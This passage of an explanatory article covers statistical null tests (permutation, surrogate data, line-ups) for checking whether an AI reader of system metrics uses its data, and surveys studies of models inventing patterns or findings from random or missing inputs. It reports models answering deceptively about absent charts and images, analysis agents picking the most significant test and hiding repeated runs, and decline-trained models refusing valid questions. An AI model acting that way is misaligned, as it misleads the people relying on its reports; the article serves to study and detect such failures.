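| A deployment took place at 11:40 | Should never appear | Should never appear | Should never appear | Should never appear |

The table uses the word "usually" because a shuffle can recreate a pattern by chance. Four hours have only 24 possible orders, including the original. The engineer should check whether each shuffled table still shows a rise before counting the reader's description of one as an error.

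The pattern of failures also shows how the reader goes wrong. If the 11:40 deployment appears in every column, the reader is repeating a stock explanation. If it appears only when errors rise, the reader is responding to the data but making up a cause for the rise.

### The permutation test

A real reading may look better than one altered reading by luck. The permutation test measures how likely that is. The engineer makes B altered datasets, gets a reading of each in a separate session, and gives every reading a score, such as the share of its claims that the *real* table supports. Whoever does the scoring should not know which reading came from the real data. Then:

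p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose the real table supports 70% of the claims in its own reading, and at most 50% of the claims in any of 19 baseline readings, each written from an altered dataset. The real score is the highest of the 20, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one baseline had also reached 70%, p would be 2/20 = 0.10. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 altered datasets, and with exactly 19 the real reading must score higher than every baseline. For a two-sided test, which also counts unusually low scores, *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) gives the minimum as 39.

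The 1 in the numerator counts the real dataset as one of the possible arrangements. Many researchers have left it out, and *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is a mistake. With 20 permutations and no real effect, the uncorrected proportion is 0.05 or less 9.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The uncorrected value can also be exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can change. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance alone.

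As with the salmon, running more tests makes a false positive more likely. If an engineer tests seven claims separately at the 0.05 level and the tests are independent, at least one will pass by luck about 30% of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each claim then needs p ≤ 0.05/7, which requires at least 139 altered datasets.

### When shuffling misleads

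The formula depends on *exchangeability*. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset's score must be equally likely to take any position in the ranking.

This holds for the null hypothesis "the reader ignores the table", whatever the data look like, because the tables then have no effect on the text and all B + 1 readings come from the same process. But rejecting this hypothesis doesn't establish much. A reader that wrote "steady trend" about every smooth curve and "erratic behaviour" about every jagged one would easily pass a test against shuffled data, even though it would describe every smooth day the same way.

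The problem gets worse when the engineer wants to test something more specific, such as whether memory use and errors are related. System data are usually *autocorrelated*, meaning that neighbouring values resemble each other. For example, memory use at 14:00 is close to what it was at 13:00. Shuffling removes this resemblance, so a shuffled series is a poor stand-in for data from a service in which memory use and errors are unrelated.

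Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, show how badly this can go wrong. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step. Zhu and Xie generated pairs of independent walks and measured their distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and detects both straight-line and curved relationships. They then shuffled one walk in each pair 199 times and calculated p as above, with a threshold of 0.05.

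| Length of series | Random walks wrongly judged related | Individual steps wrongly judged related |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

The individual steps are exchangeable, so the test works on them. It fails on the random walks themselves, and collecting more data makes it fail more often. Even with 5,000 values, unrelated walks had an average distance correlation of 0.5. Two curves that drift over a few hours will often look connected, and the claim that the leak caused the errors rests on two such curves. An engineer could study hourly changes instead of levels, but as Zhu and Xie point out, that answers a different question.

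Researchers can also read too much into a correct rejection. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) explains that a shuffle test can reject its null hypothesis because the values in a series depend on each other in some way, and the researcher may then conclude that they show the particular pattern the test statistic was meant to measure.

The simplest way to keep the autocorrelation is to shuffle blocks of consecutive hours, each longer than the stretch over which values resemble each other. This leaves fewer arrangements. Six blocks of four hours have 720 possible orders, but three blocks of eight hours have only six, so p could not fall below 1/6.

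Another method is to slide one series along the other. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) compares the real alignment with alignments up to N steps earlier or later. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time-shifting as a permutation test that allows only shifts, which preserves each series' dependence on its own past. If hours pushed past the end of the day wrap around to the start, an hourly table has 23 other alignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24. The shift test assumes that the sliding series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, which is doubtful for a day with an incident.

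A third option is a *surrogate series*, an artificial series with the same values and roughly the same autocorrelation. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives a common recipe:

1. Generate random numbers from a bell curve and arrange them in the same rank order as the data, so that the largest falls where the data's largest value falls.
2. Break this series into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave by a random amount, and add them up again.
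3. Arrange the original data in the rank order of the result.

The surrogate for memory use contains every value in the real data and changes about as gradually as the real data does, but the climb may come in the evening or not at all. The last step slightly disturbs the autocorrelation, so an iterative version repeats the adjustment until the match is close enough. The basic method doesn't suit data whose behaviour changes over time, but *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* proposes a version that does.

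### Swapped data in practice

Real data from another day avoid most of these difficulties, because they already have the right kind of autocorrelation. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) used this method to question the well-established finding that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track how much reward an animal expects from each available action. Many experiments had reported this because the neurons' firing rates rose and fell with those expected rewards, or "action values".

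Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested the standard analysis on simulated neurons. It identified action values in 42% of the neurons that tracked them and in 42% of neurons whose firing rates followed random walks. It also wrongly detected action values from a simulated task in 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Firing rates drift and expected rewards change slowly as the animal learns, so the two often correlate by chance.

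The remedy was to compare each neuron with the action values from other sessions as well as its own, and to count it only if it fit its own session's values unusually well. In one set of recordings from rats, this reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

The stricter test detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did track action values, so failing it is weak evidence that a neuron doesn't track them. The finding is still disputed. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* defends it, but accepts that slow fluctuations make a genuine link hard to demonstrate.

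The equivalent test for the web service is to score the reading of Tuesday's metrics against Tuesday's table and against the tables of many other days. If the reading fits a dozen other days just as well, it contains little information specific to Tuesday.

### Randomising the system

When the data come from a neural network, a researcher can alter the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a close parallel to the fish. The experiment replaced the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of BERT, an early language model, with random ones, so the network had learned nothing. It then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and recorded the activations. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe, the kind of small classifier described earlier, predicted this better than chance.

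Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe might still succeed, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. The paper therefore proposes comparing every finding with the same finding in randomised networks. A researcher chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, calculates it for the trained network and for B randomised copies, and puts the results into the same formula for p.

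The appendix applies this to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each.

| What the probe predicted | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | Every layer did much better | No layer was distinguishable |
| Each word's part of speech | Layers did better | Only the middle layers did better |
| The latitude and longitude of named places | Layers did much better | The final layers did better |

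Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words, and it remains after they pass through random layers. These results therefore don't mean that most of BERT's layers lack that information. Guessing is the wrong baseline because comparing against it credits the network with information that was already in its input.

The third experiment randomised the layers of a small language model, pythia-160m, but kept the trained embeddings that represent each word before it reaches those layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. So the trained layers helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

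The paper lists other null models that are easy to build, such as a network with one randomised block, a partly trained network, or a network with rotated activations. Each rules out a different explanation, so a researcher has to report which one they used. For the web service, the closest equivalent to the embeddings is the request. If the instructions mention an outage, the engineer should compare the reading with one written from the instructions alone.

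*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can all beat a random network. In its simplest example, two components, A and B, both copy an input, and the output is on if either component is on. An explanation that uses only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that uses only B. A researcher has to intervene to tell them apart. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which the B-only explanation doesn't predict.

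Tests with altered system data can show that the reader noticed a climb in memory use, but not whether a leak or heavier traffic caused it. An engineer can rule out traffic by holding it steady and seeing that memory use still climbs.

### Matching readings to data

In a matching test, an engineer chooses 12 windows of data, such as 12 days of metrics, and has the reader write about each one in a separate session. A judge then receives the readings and the windows in random order and pairs each reading with a different window. The test doesn't require anyone to predict which claims should change.

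A judge who is guessing has a 1 in 12 chance of pairing each reading correctly, so the average number of correct pairs is 12 × 1/12 = 1. This average is the same for any number of windows.

| Correct pairs out of 12 | Chance of at least this many by guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

Four correct pairs are therefore reasonable evidence that the readings contain some information about their own data, even though the judge got eight wrong. With only four windows, the judge would have to match all of them correctly to provide reasonable evidence, and it would do so by luck 1 time in 24.

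The test is easy to spoil. In the 1970s, Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff used a similar one to support claims of "remote viewing", the supposed ability to perceive distant places. Volunteers described places they could not see, and judges matched the transcripts to the places. Marks and Kammann repeated the experiments and could not confirm the result (*Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, 1978). Marks later wrote that none of their judges could match the transcripts accurately (Center for Inquiry, 1982). Critics suspected that judges in the original experiments had relied on phrases left in the transcripts, such as "second place of the day", which would help anyone who knew the order of the visits. The experimenters disputed this and had transcripts judged again.

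Dates and names cause the same problem in readings of system data. Suppose 3 of the 12 readings mention a date that also appears at the top of the table. The judge gets those three right and guesses the other nine, getting one more right on average. The judge then gets four or more right 63% of the time, even if the reader never looked at any metrics.

The safest fix is to remove dates, host names and file names before the reader sees the data, and number the hours from 1 to 24. Deleting them from the finished readings is less reliable, because phrases like "the usual Monday peak" are easy to miss.

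Quoted figures can let a judge match a reading to its data even if the interpretation is wrong. If a reading quotes "3.1%" and only one table contains that figure, a correct match shows only that the reader can copy a number. To test the interpretation, the engineer should remove the copied figures from the reading before the judge matches it.

The judge may also cause a poor result. To check, the engineer can include a second set of readings written by someone who knows the data well. If the judge can't match those either, the test is weak evidence about the reader.

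### The line-up

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a related statistical method for a single dataset, called the line-up. A viewer sees 20 plots, one of the real data and 19 of null data, which contain no real pattern of the kind in question. The viewer picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data are not special, the chance of picking them is 1 in 20, so a correct choice gives p = 0.05.

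One example plots housing costs in American cities against how comfortable the climate is. The null plots shuffle the housing costs among the cities, which keeps the costs and the climates but breaks the link between them. Viewers don't have to say in advance what to look for, or explain their choice of plot afterwards. This is the method's main advantage, since nobody can list every pattern that might appear in a plot or a reading.

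An engineer could adapt it by having the reader describe the real table and 19 altered ones. A judge who has seen none of the tables then picks the reading that stands out. If all 20 readings describe a leak after a late-morning deployment, the judge will have to guess.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) stresses that somebody must choose beforehand how to generate the null data. The real data also must not stand out for an irrelevant reason. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises charts that show real and null data in different colours, because the difference is then built into the design, so the viewer can't test it. In system data, rounding or a missing column header could set the real table apart in the same way, so all 20 tables should go through the same export.

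Buja and colleagues also require that the viewer has not seen the real plot before. A language model usually meets this requirement in a new session, unless the data are public and were in its training set.

Using several viewers can strengthen the result. Buja and colleagues calculate that if K independent viewers all pick the real plot, p falls to 0.05^K, so three viewers would give about 0.0001. But three calls to one model are not independent, because if the real reading contains an odd phrase, all three may pick it because of that phrase.

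A model can also replace the viewer. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), a vision model estimates how far each plot departs from the null hypothesis, and the test rejects the hypothesis if the real plot scores higher than all 19 others. The comparison is needed because the model may give a positive score even to a plot with no real departure.

A reader's tendency to report patterns that aren't there is worth measuring separately. Buja and colleagues describe a second procedure, the "Rorschach", in which an analyst looks at a series of null plots and an administrator counts how often the analyst reports a discovery. The analyst must believe that the real plot might be among them, since people who know there is nothing to find stop looking carefully. An engineer could test a reader the same way, using shuffled tables without saying that they are shuffled.

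### Objections to altered data

Scrambled data can look broken. In shuffled metrics, memory use might jump from 6.6 GB to 4.1 GB and back within three hours, and a capable reader may reply that the timestamps seem to be out of order. That is a good answer, but the reading changed because the reader noticed the scrambling, so the test doesn't show whether the reader used the trend in the real data. Surrogates and swapped days are better here because they look normal.

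Random data have a similar fault. No working service has error rates of 57%, 4% and 91% in consecutive hours, so any reader that makes even slight use of the table will describe it differently from real data. Passing this test shows only that the reader can tell a plausible table from an absurd one. Failing it is much more informative, because it means the reader ignored the table. The test also takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to run it first.

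A swapped day can be too similar to the real one to test the reader. If errors and memory use were flat on both Monday and Wednesday, a good reader should write nearly the same thing about both. The most useful swap is a day that mostly resembles the real one but differs in the feature that the reading describes. For the web service, this could be another weekday with the same climb in memory use but no rise in errors.

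The most serious objection is that rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that a reading depends to some extent on the data, not that it is accurate. A reader that wrote "errors fell" whenever they rose would depend on the data completely, and its reading could easily stand out in a line-up. Scoring each reading against the real table catches this case. But a reader can still score well on the easy claims while inventing a deployment, which would barely change the overall p-value.

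The neuroscience example contains a more realistic version of this problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that tracked how likely the animal was to choose an action, in a model that never calculated action values. The standard analysis still classed 38% of them as action-value neurons, because choices and expected rewards tend to change together. Comparing sessions is not enough to rule out this mistake, because the neurons do depend on what happened in their own session, but they track the probability of choosing an action rather than its value.

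## What models report when the data contain nothing to find

Suppose an engineer gives the reader a table of random numbers instead of the web service's metrics, or forgets to attach a table. The reader should report that the numbers show no pattern, or that the table is missing. Researchers have run tests like this with number series, statistical datasets, brain recordings and images. The models often reported findings anyway, although how often they did so depended heavily on the model and the wording of the request.

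### Random number series

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain in one sentence "the regularity" in each of 724 series of five whole numbers. The title is Francis Bacon's term for a group of human biases that includes seeing more order in the world than there is. Some series followed a simple rule, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. A hundred consisted of random numbers from 1 to 99, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49.

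All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. When the series was random, they described it as random only 12.8% of the time on average. The rules they proposed instead included elaborate ones from o3 and o4-mini based on atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes, none of which fitted the numbers.

Ishikawa and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model it could call a series random if it found no significant regularity.

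| Model | Random series described as random, ordinary prompt | With permission to answer "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% |

With the permission, the models did as well or slightly better on series that followed a rule. So four of the five models could usually tell a random series from a regular one, but under the ordinary prompt they still stated a rule for random series.

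Permission helped less when a random series looked orderly. In another hundred series, the random numbers always increased, as in 17, 25, 33, 43, 50. The models described these as random 4.8% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 36.4% with permission. System data often look like this. For example, memory use can drift upwards for four hours without following any rule, and a reader may still report one.

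A model can also be too quick to answer "random". Some of the series followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, as in 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. Ishikawa and colleagues counted "random" as a success for these series, but an engineer would want to know both the pattern and the exception. When permitted to answer "random", o4-mini did so for 59% of one group of such series.

In the same study, o3 graded all the answers, including its own, which tested whether a model can catch its own false patterns. Ishikawa and colleagues report that o3 accepted only 52 of its 100 answers about random series, and conclude that it proposes patterns it can recognise as wrong. But 28 of the 52 accepted answers were that the series was random. The other 72 of the 100 answers proposed patterns, of which o3 accepted 24 and rejected 48. A few of the 24 may have been correct, since five random numbers sometimes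 fit a rule by chance.

Rejecting two thirds of its own patterns is a reasonable result for a critic, but o3's grading prompt included the rule that had generated each series, which showed which ones were random. A critic of system data doesn't have that information.

### Analysis agents on null datasets

An AI agent that analyses a real dataset has many more ways to find a pattern than a model given five numbers, because it can choose which variables to include and which statistical tests to run. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a test of such agents on null data, in which the explanatory variable has no relationship with the outcome. The agents still sometimes answered with a strong "Yes". In one case, an agent asked whether having children is linked to extramarital affairs gave a score of 80 and concluded that people with children were less likely to have affairs.

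Two mistakes accounted for the vast majority of these answers. In some cases, including the one about affairs, the agent read a high p-value as strong evidence, although a high p-value means chance could easily have produced the result. In others, the agent tried several statistical models and relied on the one with the most significant result.

A critic can catch the first mistake by comparing the conclusion with the p-value. The second is harder to catch because the final report may mention only the model that worked. Running enough tests makes a false positive likely, as with the dead salmon, so the critic needs the full list of tests to catch this mistake. Owen and Bye's agents hid their repeated training runs in much the same way.

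The data had some effect on the agents' answers, which moved towards "Yes" when the explanatory variable accounted for just 1% of the variation in the outcome.

The conclusion can also depend on the persona the agent is given. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on four language models tested the same hypotheses on three real datasets. One hypothesis was that exposure to television news predicts ideological misalignment. Independent runs frequently disagreed about whether the data supported a given hypothesis. Changing the persona in the prompt shifted the results systematically, even among analyses that a separate AI auditor had approved. Such an auditor is a critic model, so a critic can approve analyses that look sound but whose conclusions depend partly on the prompt.

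*When AI Does Science* (2025) tests three discoveries by KOSMOS, an AI system that does scientific research with little supervision, against null models. KOSMOS had analysed data on the effects of radiation and reported, among other things, that a set of 12 genes predicted patients' survival. The evaluation compared this set with thousands of random sets of the same size, because a random set may also predict survival to some extent. Of the three discoveries, one clearly held up, one failed and one was ambiguous.

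*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail, instead of building the most persuasive case for it, because the evidence against a claim is often an analysis nobody ran. A run on null data can supply that evidence, whereas a critic that only checks the finished report can't.

### Brain recordings and teacher forcing

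Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups have trained models to turn these recordings into the sentence a person was reading, and some reported high scores. The aim is to let people who can't speak communicate without brain surgery.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, showed that the scores were misleading. Part of the problem was a technique called *teacher forcing*. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. With teacher forcing, an evaluation goes like this:

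1. The model receives the recording and predicts the first word.
2. The evaluator discards the prediction and gives the model the real first word.
3. The model predicts the second word from the recording and the real first word.
4. The evaluator again substitutes the real word, and so on to the end of the sentence.

If E is the recording, the model predicts word *t* from different information in the two cases:

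with teacher forcing: P(word *t* | real words 1 to *t* − 1, E)

without teacher forcing: P(word *t* | the model's own words 1 to *t* − 1, E)

Suppose the person read "It's not a particularly good film". When the model predicts the fifth word, it has seen "It's not a particularly", so "good" is an easy guess without any recording. If it guesses "bad" instead, the evaluator gives it "good" before it predicts the next word, so its mistakes never accumulate. Teacher forcing is sensible in training because it speeds up learning, but in an evaluation it reveals most of the answer. Nobody could use it with a real patient, because the patient's sentence is unknown.

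Jo and colleagues trained one copy of each model on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested both copies on both kinds of input. The next table gives the results for BART, the language model in the system they were re-examining. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the real sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score with teacher forcing | Score without |
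|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score. But the scores within each column are almost the same, so removing teacher forcing would have lowered the score without revealing that the model was not using the recordings. The test with random numbers revealed this, because a model that had never received a brain recording scored about as well as one trained on thousands.

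In one example, a person read a remark that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the EEG model and the random-number model produced the same garbled sentence about a "good movie". Without it, the EEG model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the random-number model wrote about a man who studied politics at the University of Virginia. The training sentences came from film reviews and Wikipedia, and both models had apparently defaulted to the opening of a typical biography.

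The result was less clear for one version, built on the language model T5. When trained on EEG and scored without teacher forcing, it did about a point better on EEG than on random numbers. The difference could come from a trace of real information in the EEG or from variation between runs.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models, including T5, and could not statistically distinguish the scores on EEG from those on noise. They still conclude that decoding text from EEG is feasible. They attribute the poor results to the older datasets, which didn't have people return to the same sentences in several sessions, although the signal for the same sentence changes from day to day.

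They therefore made new recordings of two people who silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They also scored each model on how closely it could predict the list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, instead of asking it to write the sentence. Every model did better with real recordings, where the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.17, than with noise, where it was between 0.01 and 0.07.

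This is evidence that the recordings contain some information about the sentences, but it falls far short of reading thoughts. When the models had to write text, they still did almost no better with real recordings than with noise. Most of the advantage on the new measure also disappeared when Zhang, Bao and colleagues replaced the repeated sentences with new ones. They roughly estimate that matching machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence. Their study does show that failing a noise test doesn't necessarily mean a whole type of data is useless, since the particular recordings or the score may be at fault.

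### Images that were never sent

Unlike the number series and noisy recordings, the test in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave the models nothing to describe. The researchers sent 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", to leading models of late 2025 without including the images or mentioning that they were missing. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither pointed out the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

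On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with convincing anatomical detail.

These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images, so a critic given only the text has little basis for spotting the fault. It would catch the fault if it were also given the exact input the reader received. If a table fails to load for the reader but loads for the critic, the critic will check the claims against a table the reader never saw, and may pass any that happen to be right.

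Many of the invented findings were alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, from chest X-rays to photographs of moles, 200 times each and with no image attached. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer, were much more common than normal results and refusals combined. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, to imitate the input a model receives when a user uploads a file. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often the model would invent findings without that statement, though it is good evidence of what the model invents.

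The models also did well on image benchmarks without the images. On average across four models and six benchmarks, they kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of a set of microscopy questions correctly with the images and 44% without them, or 71% of its normal accuracy. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. But if every question had five options, guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 would still have kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing.

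A more extreme result came from a small language model that can't process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to infer the answers from the questions alone. The explanations it wrote without X-rays were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

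OpenAI had run a similar test before it released GPT-5 in 2025. It removed every chart from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a second test, where the models had to use a broken web browsing tool, the rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5, which is encouraging for AI readers that have to fetch their own logs. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model on tasks made impossible by a broken tool or missing content, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

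The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the next two versions on the missing-chart test.

| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |

These figures may not be comparable with the earlier 9%, because OpenAI describes the scoring differently. But GPT-5.2 was clearly worse than GPT-5.1, even though its rate of deception in ordinary use was much lower (1.6% compared with 7.7%). A model can therefore have a low rate of deception overall but a high rate when data are missing.

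OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers a later model and measures deception on conversations that resemble ordinary use. For health questions, it lists the model's worse performance at seeking context when information may be missing as one of its main weaknesses.

### How a question supplies its own answer

In all these experiments, the request and its setting made some answers more likely before the model saw any data, and when the data were missing or empty, the model gave a likely answer anyway. A request to explain "the regularity" implies that there is one. In the EEG tests, the real preceding words made the next word easy to guess. A question about a chest X-ray suggests the findings that usually appear in such questions.

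Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give this idea a mathematical form. Training examples almost always include the right image, so training never teaches the model what to do without one. They suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually come with such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

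The sum covers all the images that might have come with the question.

The same formula can describe the web service. Suppose 80% of the tables sent with the request "Explain this afternoon's outage" show rising errors, and the reader reports a rise for 95% of those tables and 5% of the others. Without a table, it would then report a rise with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. This may also explain the alarming diagnoses, because people usually ask about an image when it shows something unusual.

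Ahmed and colleagues also calculate how much a model loses in training if it ignores the images completely. With A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question, the lowest loss it can reach rises by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty, so this difference is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, the difference is close to zero and training hardly penalises the model for ignoring the image. In practice, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across the ten kinds of image studied. A reader could therefore depend heavily on one kind of system data and barely on another, so an engineer should test each kind separately.

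The averaging formula is an assumption about what happens inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there may be two processes. The model may answer from patterns in the text without forming a picture, or it may build a false internal picture and answer from that. Rewriting questions to remove hints might fix the first process but not the second.

To look for evidence, they recorded the activations of two open models while the models answered questions about real images. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. If the model instead objected that it had no image, they labelled the original answer "non-mirage-like". They also rephrased each question four times, which sometimes turned a mirage into an objection. This gave them pairs of answers about the same image with different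 labels.

Simple probes could often predict the label from the activations. On single answers from these pairs, one kind of probe was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Probes that used the difference between two matched answers reached 71% to 97%, and did best on radiology questions that contain few hints. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that the variation between benchmarks reflects two processes, and leave causal tests to future work.

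Their labels also have a weakness that affects any comparison of answers given with and without the data. If an X-ray is normal and the model's default answer is "normal", the two answers will match even if the model examined the X-ray carefully. Likewise, a reader that reports rising errors with and without the table may still have used the table if errors did rise that day. A match is much stronger evidence that the model ignored the data when the data show something unexpected.

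### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to decline when an image can't answer the question. They showed the model each question with four different images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and one of a completely different kind. The model learned to answer when given the right image and decline otherwise. An earlier training stage taught it to match questions with their images.

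They used this method on ten open models, training some of them more than once. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the original models answered as if the image were the right one 45.0% to 88.2% of the time. After training, they did so 2.9% to 18.1% of the time. The table gives the average of four training runs for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Error | Before training | After training |
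|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, of a different kind | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. People found these cases difficult too, and two annotators who labelled a sample disagreed about 46 of 140 answers to such images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank ones. The automatic judge also flagged too many answers, so all the error rates are probably somewhat overestimated.

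For the web service, giving the reader Wednesday's metrics instead of Tuesday's is like giving it another patient's X-ray. If the table has no dates, the reader can't detect the swap, however well it has learned to decline. It would be safer for a program to check the date and host name before the reader receives the table.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the method, which is that models also decline valid questions. The share they declined varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs of the same model, and it tended to be highest in the runs with the fewest unsupported answers. In one run of another model, the rate of unsupported answers fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of the questions that it should have answered.

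Ahmed and colleagues also tested which training examples mattered. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right image raised its rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding general examples of refusal, in which the image was right but the question had no answer, still left the rate at 77.3%. Training on all four kinds of image lowered it to 6.1%. So a company that trains its own reader only on past incidents with complete metrics could be teaching it to answer even when the metrics are missing. Including some incidents with blank or swapped metrics would be a sensible precaution.

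### Is the prompt to blame?

One objection is that the prompt led the models to report patterns. When researchers ask for "the regularity" in a series, a model has no obvious way to answer that there isn't one, and people also try to find a pattern when a teacher tells them to.

The number-series study largely supports this reply. One extra sentence raised GPT-4.1's rate of correct "random" answers from 5% to 83% and Llama 3.3's from 0% to 86%. But Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its rate of unsupported answers, from 44.7% to 89.9%. OpenAI also partly blames strict output rules for GPT-5.2's failures. An engineer who measures a high rate of invention with one prompt therefore shouldn't assume the model will behave the same way with another.

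But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer "random" helped only a little, and strict output rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. Even under lenient rules, GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the questions about missing charts. Real requests are also usually leading. An engineer who asks what caused an outage assumes that there was one and that the data can explain it, so a test with a leading prompt fairly measures what that engineer would get.

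Instructions that sound careful can also backfire. Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data", a common instruction in tests with images. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, presumably because the instruction implies that visual evidence exists. Telling a reader to rely only on the attached metrics could have the same effect if the metrics are missing.

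An explicit instruction to decline works better, but it can also make a model decline questions when the data are good. With such an instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers to only 7.0% of the questions with blank or wrong images, but it also declined 38.0% of the questions with the right image. When it first had to decide whether it could answer the question from the image, it gave unsupported answers to 0.8% and declined 71.4%. Permission to answer "random" did not have this drawback for simple number series, perhaps because a model can easily check a rule against five numbers. A model reading real metrics could fall anywhere between these cases, so the engineer should measure how often it declines good data as well as how often it invents findings.

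The test should use the same prompt and output format as the working system, without saying that the data are missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. A test that includes such a warning can therefore underestimate how well the reader can do without data. If the format has a required field for the cause of an incident, that field should accept "no data" and "no cause found", or the reader will have to violate the format to answer correctly.

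## Readings of a neural network's activations

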